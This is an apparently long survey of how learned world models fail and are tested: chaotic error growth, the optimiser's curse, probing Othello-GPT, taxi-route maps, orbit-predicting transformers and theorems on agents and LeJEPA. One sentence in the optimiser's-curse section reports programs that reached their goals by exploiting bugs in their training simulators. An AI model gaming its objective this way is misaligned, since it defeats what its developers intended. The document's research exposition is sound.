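The hypothesis with the smallest divergence may not be the best one for the task. Suppose weather forecaster A scores 0.05 bits better than forecaster B on every ordinary day, but A gives a rare snowstorm a chance of one in a billion and B gives it one in a thousand. A single storm adds about 20 bits more to A's loss than to B's, which cancels A's advantage from 400 ordinary days. Someone who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella might still prefer A. Jewson reviews methods that let users replace the logarithmic measure with one that reflects what they care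 about.

A learner may also fail to settle on the least bad hypothesis in some practical settings. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted standard linear models, which assume that noise has the same strength everywhere, to simulated data whose noise varied in strength. As the sample grew, the learner moved to worse models with more variables.

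### Errors that double

The size of an error today says little about its size later, because some systems shrink errors and others magnify them. Suppose the difference in temperature between a cup of coffee and the room halves every 20 minutes. An error of 8 degrees in the coffee's starting temperature then shrinks to 1 degree within an hour. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially instead. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give a formula for how long a forecast stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ if the first measurement has an error $\delta_0$:

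$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0} = (\text{doubling time}) \times \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so a measurement a thousand times as accurate extends it by only about ten error-doubling times, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

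A pond of fast-breeding fish gives a simple example. Let $r_t$ be the fish population in week $t$ as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and suppose that

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t).$$

A population that starts at 0.300 reaches about 0.87 after seven weeks, while one that starts at 0.301 reaches about 0.77. The difference has grown from 0.001 to more than 0.1, nearly doubling every week. At that rate, how long a forecast stays within 0.1 of the true value depends on the error in the first measurement as follows.

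| Error in the first measurement | Weeks until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | about 7 |
| One in a million | about 17 |
| One in a billion | about 27 |

A modeller who knows this rule exactly has complete laws for the pond but still can't forecast its population a year ahead. Regular measurements can keep short-term forecasts accurate. If someone counts the fish every week to within 0.001, the forecast for the following week is never wrong by more than about 0.004, because one step of the rule magnifies an error at most fourfold. The formula applies only while errors are small, since the population always stays between 0 and 1 and errors therefore can't keep doubling forever.

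### When the laws are slightly wrong

If the laws are right and only the measurement is uncertain, a forecaster can give probabilities instead of a single forecast. The forecaster runs the laws forward from many populations that fit the measurement. The results spread out over time, but they correctly describe what is still uncertain.

This no longer works if the rule is slightly wrong. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a pond whose true rule differs a little from the one above. The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. They started 1,024 simulated populations close together and ran them forward under both rules. The two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the forecaster using the slightly wrong rule was confident about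 outcomes that did not happen.

They repeated the test with 2,048 starting points. After eight weeks, the forecasts agreed well in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were as far apart as in the original example. Someone who has only the faulty rule can't tell in which cases the forecasts agree.

Even the four-week forecasts led to large losses in simulations. Frigg and colleagues simulated a casino that took bets on the pond four weeks ahead and set its odds with the faulty rule. The gamblers had no information that the casino lacked. Each started with £1,000 and always bet a tenth of their money on outcomes within one range of probabilities, such as between an eighth and a quarter. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine gamblers had at least ten times their starting money and the other two were broke. In simulations from the other starting points, most casinos with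 £1 million went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted much beyond 40 rounds. The casino's forecasts were usually only slightly wrong, but it had to accept any bet at the odds it set, so it lost money wherever those odds were too generous.

Frigg and colleagues conclude that people who use such models for prediction should have to show that small errors in the rules do not ruin the forecasts. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, agree that such errors can be ruinous. For instance, if the equations of flow leave out the viscosity of air, they predict that aeroplanes cannot fly, even though viscosity hardly matters in most of the air around them. But they say climate modellers usually find that small changes to a model make little difference to its overall results. They also deny that mathematics shows the ruinous cases to be typical, partly because there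 is no natural way to measure what share of slightly different rules would be ruinous. People therefore have to examine each model's record.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. However, Frigg and colleagues knew of no rigorous proof that the instability they describe makes forecasts diverge in general, and offered plausibility arguments instead. The fish pond example shows that a nearly perfect model can give terrible probabilities. Testing is needed to find out whether a particular model does this, and the answer depends on how far ahead its users need to predict.

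### Why choosing by a model seeks out its errors

A forecaster who uses a model to make a prediction every day encounters its errors at their usual rate. An agent that uses the model to pick the best of several plans will encounter them more often, because the plan that looks best may be one the model overestimates.

Suppose every available plan is worth 100, and the model's estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 10. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate.

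| Number of plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 100 |
| 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 |

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The more plans the agent compares, the more it overestimates the one it chooses. In this example, the result is worse than the agent predicted, but the choice does no harm because all the plans are equally good.

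An agent loses more if its model's estimates are less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose ten familiar plans are worth 100 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 5. Ten unfamiliar plans are worth 80 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 40. The highest estimate averages about 108 among the familiar plans and about 142 among the unfamiliar ones. The agent therefore picks an unfamiliar plan about 94% of the time, and loses 20 each time it does. An agent that chose at random would lose only 10 on average.

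An agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were could discount them. If it knew that unfamiliar plans were worth 80 on average and that estimates far above 80 were probably mistakes, it would pick a familiar plan. But the agent would need a correct model of its world model's errors, which a limited agent may not have.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists three ways besides noise that this can go wrong, drawn from Manheim's earlier work with Scott Garrabrant. The model may leave out factors that matter only in extreme cases. For example, a model fitted to fields with up to 50 kilograms of fertiliser might predict a huge harvest from 500 kilograms, which would actually kill the crop. The system may follow different rules once the agent pushes it far enough, as when one more car turns heavy traffic into a jam. Or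 the model may treat a sign as a cause. A barometer helps to predict storms, but a model with this error might predict that holding the needle in place would prevent them.

Manheim also cites programs that achieved their goals by finding and exploiting bugs in the simulators where they learned. A simulator is a world model, and these bugs were errors in it.

Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose ten fishing crews share a lake that can replace 60 tonnes of fish a year, and each crew correctly calculates that taking 10 tonnes would be harmless if nobody else fished. Together they take 100 tonnes and the stock collapses. Other agents may also exploit a model on purpose. Manheim gives the example of the energy company Enron, which legally manipulated electricity prices by timing plant maintenance to take advantage of the known method for setting them.

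### What a controller has to represent

Manheim argues that such failures are inevitable because agents cannot fully represent even moderately complex systems. He cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which he takes to imply that any attempt to control a system more complex than the model will be imperfect.

In their 1970 paper, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby considered a regulator that responds to a system's state and is meant to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They showed that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, which is all they meant by calling it a model of the system. It may give the same response to a huge number of different states, so the theorem does not require it to match the system part for part.

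A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. The molecules of air in the room can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, and the thermostat sorts all of these arrangements into two groups. It still keeps the temperature within a degree or so of 20, because the other differences between arrangements don't matter for that purpose.

A controller fails if it cannot make a distinction that matters. If a machine can have eight faults that each need a different repair, and a repair robot can only sort them into four groups, the robot must sometimes make the wrong repair. Manheim is therefore right that a smaller agent cannot perfectly control everything in a complex system, though many tasks require far less.

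### Learners designed to expect their own errors

One way to address all these problems is for the agent to keep learning, as small agents should under the big world hypothesis. Continued learning helps most when the best small model changes over time. Suppose the learner with the hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6 watches 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and someone then swaps it for a 30% coin. The learner is by then so confident in 0.6 that it typically needs about 1,000 more tosses to favor 0.3. If it counted only the latest 50 tosses, it would need about 26.

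Forgetting will sometimes make the learner switch hypotheses for no good reason, because 50 tosses are weak evidence. It also doesn't help with the fair coin, for which both hypotheses are false however recent the data. The learner would need a way to notice that its hypotheses were not good enough, and it would have to add new ones.

Another response is to use hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents none of whose hypotheses fully describes the true world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result over the set.

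For the machine that prints a 1 in every odd position, an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the even positions, and it is false if those probabilities are wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can require a 1 in every odd position and allow any bits in the even ones. It is true however the even bits are produced, so the agent can learn the pattern and benefit from it without understanding the rest of the machine.

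For the fair coin, a hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.65 and may change from toss to toss. If someone sells a ticket for 55p that pays £1 on heads, the learner that is sure the chance is 0.6 buys it and loses 5p on average. The cautious agent declines, because in the worst case the ticket is worth 45p. But it also declines the ticket at 47p, when buying it would earn 3p on average. The guarantee still requires the truth to fit at least one of the sets. Wider sets make this easier, but they also make the agent turn down more good offers. The sets of distributions that Dalrymple and colleagues allow in a world model involve the same trade-off.

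The third approach keeps Solomonoff's idea but accepts models that are sometimes wrong. In the LessWrong post *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015) gives the example of running a cut-down version of Solomonoff induction on 50 years of stock prices. It would look for short programs that reproduce every price exactly and run out of time before finding a useful one. Methods that work in practice smooth the data, discard part of it as noise and use models that fit only roughly.

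Manfred points out that Solomonoff induction already accommodates such models, because adding a list of its errors makes an inexact program exact. For example, if a short model gets 1% of a million bits wrong, a list of the 10,000 errors takes about 81,000 bits, so the model and the list together are still far shorter than the data. The structure function divides data into a model and an unexplained remainder in the same way. This division credits a rough model for what it explains but doesn't provide a way to find the model, which Manfred leaves as an open question.

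The agent also has to allow for its own limits when it reports how sure it is. If a prime number is too large to find, nobody can calculate its last digit, but a sensible predictor can give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a quarter each. Manfred adds that the spread of forecasts within one model understates the uncertainty, because the model itself may be wrong. A forecast therefore has to include the disagreement between models too. Considering several slightly different rules would have helped the casino at the fish pond, but only if some of them were close enough to the true one.

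A commenter on Manfred's post objects that trying to predict every observation wastes computing power on details that hardly matter for the task. The commenter prefers methods that devote a model's limited capacity to the features a particular task needs. Such a model can be much smaller, but whoever trains it has to know the task in advance.

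## Whether accurate predictions show that a model has captured how the world works

A model that predicts well for one task may be little help with another. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and spacecraft. Either model can predict where Mars will be next month, but planning a spacecraft's route requires Newton's law, because a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse.

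A learned world model could resemble Kepler's or Newton's, and its forecasts alone may not show which, because different models can fit the same data. Researchers therefore train networks on small artificial worlds with known rules and compare what the networks learned with those rules.

### A board inside a network trained on moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only lists of the squares played, with no board or rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

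Memory alone cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games with all four openings.

The researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read a fact, such as the colour of the disc on a square, from the activity inside a network. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes of an untrained network were wrong about 26%. Linear probes, which are simpler and can only add up weighted activity, were wrong at least 20% of the time. But the result depends on how the researcher describes the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and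 Wattenberg, reports linear representations in the same network, using probes trained to identify discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output changed for one disc, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. They tested 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. The predictions had about 0.1 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with about 2.6 if they had not changed. The network was using its representation of the board to predict moves, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

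In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has captured how a game works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column is full on one but not the other.

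Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer sequences. If a model has learned a city's map, it should allow the same onward routes after two routes that end at the same corner, and different sets of onward routes after two that end at different corners.

The test used transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan where real taxi passengers had got in and out. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The two middle columns give scores from 0 to 1.

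| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same corner, same onward routes | Different corners, different onward routes | Valid trips without detours | Valid trips with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, only 69% of its trips remained valid, whereas a driver with a map would have worked out a new route.

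They also drew the map that each network's directions implied. Their method added a new street only when the directions could not fit the real streets. The map for the random-walk network still had streets that pointed the wrong way, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and many that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors could not explain the network's map.

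However, only the random-walk network coped with detours. It completed 97% of trips when detours replaced half of its turns, and 74% when they replaced three quarters. A model whose map is incoherent by this measure can therefore still be good enough to reach a destination.

The random-walk network had far more training data than the shortest-route network, 4.7 billion tokens (here, mostly single turns) compared with 120 million. But the network trained on routes with traffic had 1.7 billion and did no better than the one with 120 million, so the variety of the routes probably mattered more than the amount of data. In Othello, too, the network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

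### Testing a model by what it learns next

A scientist who knows the laws of a system can learn something new about it from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the data. The test fine-tunes a network (trains it a little further) on a small new task and examines how it generalises.

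Their simplest world is a row of up to five squares. A counter starts on square 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of its final square.
3. Ask the fine-tuned network to label new sequences.
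4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network has learned the row of squares, sequences that end on the same square should get the same label each time. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately because a network that always answers 0 would have the first but not the second. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is uninformative.

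| Network | Same square, same label | Different square, different label |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (an older type that updates a running memory) | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Both networks had learned to predict legal moves 100% of the time. They scored higher with fewer squares, and the transformer did consistently worse than the other types tested.

In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer for the same board and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An identical network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the transformer more likely to use the board in a new task.

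A possible explanation from Vafa and colleagues is that the networks had kept only as much of the board as their original task required. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves.

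This is compatible with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT contains a representation of the board. The probes learned to read the board from thousands of labelled positions, whereas the fine-tuned networks had to rely on it after only 100 examples, although nothing directed them to it. The fine-tuning test is demanding but useful, since networks that scored better on it also did better on other new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which colour had more discs.

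### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers learned to predict the next position from 20 billion tokens of this data. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

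They then fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 values calculated from the planets' true masses, velocities and positions. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Finally, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ as

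$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

They used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers, and repeated the search for five random samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad \text{and} \quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five formulas omit the distance. The search found Newton's law every time when a simpler learner predicted the force from the true masses and positions, so the search did not cause these errors.

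A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the test could seem unfair because the network could not have learned the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so the other force values in that system differ only because the distance changes. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search then gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which weakens with distance but is still not Newton's law.

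The test can only check for a world model that the analyst has specified in advance. A failure therefore shows that the network did not generalise according to Newtonian mechanics, but not what it did instead.

### Getting a network from Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of this failure and traced it to three design choices.

Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and it began training with no information that bin 3,000 lay next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that it learned this only partly. The best linear estimate of position from its internal codes for the bins had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot work out a planet's distance from the sun, which it needs to calculate the pull of gravity.

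In smaller experiments with simple waves, they measured how the map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52 \, \frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

According to this formula, halving the number of bins reduces the error in the map by about 60%, the same reduction as using 2.2 times as much data. But bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse, so the researchers tried giving the network exact coordinates instead.

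Exact coordinates also led to small errors that built up when the network predicted many steps ahead from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct for errors. With a suitable amount of noise, exact coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

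Even then, the network learned Kepler's ellipses and not Newton's force. The remaining cause was how many past positions it could see. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its last two:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a(r_t)$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions needs something like this acceleration to predict well. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Linear probes found the following $R^2$ values.

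| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions also made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The other network had a more accurate picture of the force but predicted less well, so anyone choosing between them by their forecasts would have picked the Keplerian one.

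In a lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues write that the key is a few simple assumptions that match the structure of the physical world, rather than more data or a larger network. The experiments support this for planets, but the researchers already knew that two was the right number of positions to give the network. Every sun in their simulations also had the same mass, unlike in Vafa's. A sun's mass can't be worked out from two positions, so a network limited to two would do badly on Vafa's data.

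They also used linear probes to look for the force. Such probes show that a network contains the information, but not that the network would apply it to a new task. They speculate that the Newtonian network would generalize better to situations unlike its training, as Newton's laws do.

### A theorem that capable agents must have a model

The networks in these experiments had narrow tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead considers agents that can pursue many different goals, and proves that a sufficiently capable one must have learned how its world works. Anyone can recover the model by observing the agent's choices.

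The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current state, and that there are at least two actions. It also assumes that action $a$ in state $s$ moves the world to state $s'$ with a fixed probability, and that the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The model to be recovered is the full list of these probabilities.

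A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent may be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth $n$ it must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds}),$$

where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

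Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to find that figure without seeing the door. The researcher gives the robot a goal that involves pressing the button ten times. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm first and the door then opens at most $r$ times, or if it raises its right arm first and the door then opens more than $r$ times. The arm it raises shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

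| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Arm the best possible robot raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The robot switches arms between 6 and 7, so the researcher can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, a switch between 69 and 70 would narrow the range to 69.4–70.4%. The researcher can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

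An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability $p$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.7, this gives the following limits.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

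Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays below some limit for very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, an agent that fails 10% of the time on goals of depth 100 is only guaranteed to have estimated that probability to within about 0.005, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the event can happen.

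An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. To open the door with one press, a robot only has to know which button is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents broke the theorem's main assumption because they failed completely at some goals at every depth. The average error of the recovered model still fell as depth increased, at about the rate in the formula, as long as the agents did well on average.

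### What the theorem means for limited agents

The theorem establishes much more than Conant and Ashby's result, which only requires a regulator to respond the same way to the same state. But the theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain the information. Richens and colleagues say it does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan.

It also implies that an agent too small to store an adequate approximation of all its world's transition probabilities cannot keep its failure rate low on every goal. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 of these probabilities, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. An agent this limited might still be very good at the goals people actually give it.

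The results for the taxi networks are consistent with this. The network trained on shortest routes had a poor map and could not reach its destinations after detours, while the one trained on random walks had a better map and could still reach them. The theorem would guarantee an accurate map if a network could reliably satisfy enough long and varied demands about routes, which is a much stronger requirement than predicting legal turns along familiar routes.

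The theorem requires an agent to see the whole state of the world, which real agents rarely do. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two arms every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

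Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work for agents that do not choose at random. For example, the robot can be asked to bet on either three openings of the door in a row or one failure. The best robot bets on the three openings, which have a chance of 34%, because a failure has a chance of only 30%. But it prefers a failure to four openings in a row, which have a chance of 24%. These two choices are enough to place the door's probability of opening between about 0.68 and 0.72.

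The extension to hidden states proves less than it seems to, because it measures success by what really happens, even if the agent cannot observe it. An agent to which every state looks the same could still achieve Cifuentes's goals by moving at random if it made the right bet at the start. But choosing that bet would require probabilities that it could not learn from its observations. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent can be perfect without knowing the underlying world. Such an agent needs at most a model that is complete for its own observations.

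### When training recovers the true variables

Another approach is to prove in advance that a training method will find the true structure. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) does this for LeJEPA, a method that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. LeJEPA trains a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, so that successive frames of a video get similar lists. The network could meet this goal by giving every image the same list, so LeJEPA also requires the numbers, taken over all images, to follow a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in every direction.

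Suppose each image depends on a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints. Suppose also that these variables are independent of one another, that each follows a bell curve, and that each changes from frame to frame according to

$$z_{\text{next}} = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \times \text{noise},$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the noise also follows a bell curve. Klindt and colleagues prove that a network with the best possible LeJEPA score must have recovered the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection. This holds however complicated the link between the variables and the images is, provided that the images determine the variables.

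The proof depends on how well successive frames match. If one of the network's outputs is simply proportional to a hidden variable, its values in successive frames have a correlation of $\rho$. If it depends on the variable's square, the correlation falls to $\rho^2$, and for the cube to $\rho^3$ (after suitable adjustments to keep these parts separate). With $\rho = 0.9$, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. For an output that mixes them in shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ that add up to 1, the correlation is

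$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho,$$

and it reaches $\rho$ only if all the weight is on $w_1$. Any distortion therefore lowers the score.

A rotated model is like a street map turned by 30 degrees. The distances are still right, so plans that depend only on distance work just as well. But a single output of the model may mix two joint angles. *DSReg* (2026) presents a follow-up method designed to recover each variable separately, up to order and sign.

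Training never reaches a perfect score, so Klindt and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect ones. If the match between frames falls short of the best possible by $g$, and the spread of the outputs differs from the target by $\varepsilon$, then the average squared error, added up over all variables, is at most

$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \quad \text{where } D = \frac{g}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

For example, if $\rho = 0.9$, $g = 0.009$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the error is at most 0.06, while each true variable has a variance of 1.

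Klindt and colleagues prove that the bell curve is the only distribution for which this kind of recovery is guaranteed, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that stay the same over time. They tested this with images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed bell curves and changed slowly at random, the network recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.95. When an agent moved the same arm towards targets, filmed by the same camera, the $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5.

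In the taxi, Othello and robot-arm experiments, networks learned more about the world from random behaviour than from skilled behaviour. Skilled drivers and players encounter only a small share of the possible situations, so their records leave out much of what a model would need after a mistake. This is a problem for developers because much recorded data comes from people and machines pursuing goals.

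Klindt and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the hidden variables of the real world follow bell curves. They argue that many useful variables are sums of many small effects, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. It covers how a network represents the state of the world, but the network must still learn how actions change that state.

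### What each kind of test can reveal

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | The model predicts well on similar data | Whether it would cope with a new task or a detour |
| Probing a network's activity | The network contains certain information | Whether it uses the information |
| Changing that activity | The network uses the information for its present task | Whether it would use it for another task |
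| Detours and comparisons of long sequences | The model keeps track of where it is | How it does so, and what happens in untested situations |
| Fine-tuning on small new tasks | The network generalises in line with a proposed model of the world | If it does not, what it relies on instead |
| Recovering a model from an agent's choices | The choices contain accurate probabilities | Whether the agent plans with them |
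| A proof about the training method | Good training recovers the true variables | Whether the real world meets the assumptions |

Accurate predictions on one familiar task are weak evidence that a model has captured how the world works. The evidence is much stronger if the predictions stay accurate across long sequences, forced detours and many different goals.

Most of these tests require someone who already knows the true state or rules of the world. Someone can know these for Othello, but not for a network trained on video of real streets. Comparing sequences requires less knowledge, because a tester only has to know that two histories lead to the same place, such as standing still and walking once around a block where nothing has changed. The extra tower in the generated castle was a failure of this kind, and the user could notice it without knowing how the castle was built.

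## What can be proved about a learned model

Mathematical guarantees can extend the results of such tests to untested cases, but each guarantee depends on a premise that someone still has to check.

### From one-step errors to the value of a plan

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, gives a limit on a model's error in predicting the total reward a plan will earn, based on a limit on its error in predicting a single step.

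Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent's total discounted reward is then at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The usual measure of one-step error is the total variation distance $d$, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. If a door opens 70% of the time and the model predicts 69.9%, $d$ is 0.001.

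If the model has the rewards right and $d$ is at most 0.001 for every state and action, the lemma gives

$$|\text{true value} - \text{model's estimate}| \le \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.01^2} = 9.9.$$

Roughly speaking, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, so the model can make an error at each of about 100 steps, and one early error can change the plan's value by up to about 100. An error of a tenth of a percentage point per step can therefore become an error of about 10 on a scale of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the possible error grows with the square of the horizon.

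The original lemma overstates large errors, because a forecast that has already gone completely wrong cannot go wrong again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking how much probability the model's forecast and the true distribution still share. After $t$ steps they share at least $(1-d)^t$, so the error in value is at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[1-(1-d)^t\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

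The two bounds compare as follows for a discount of 0.99.

| One-step error $d$ | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 |

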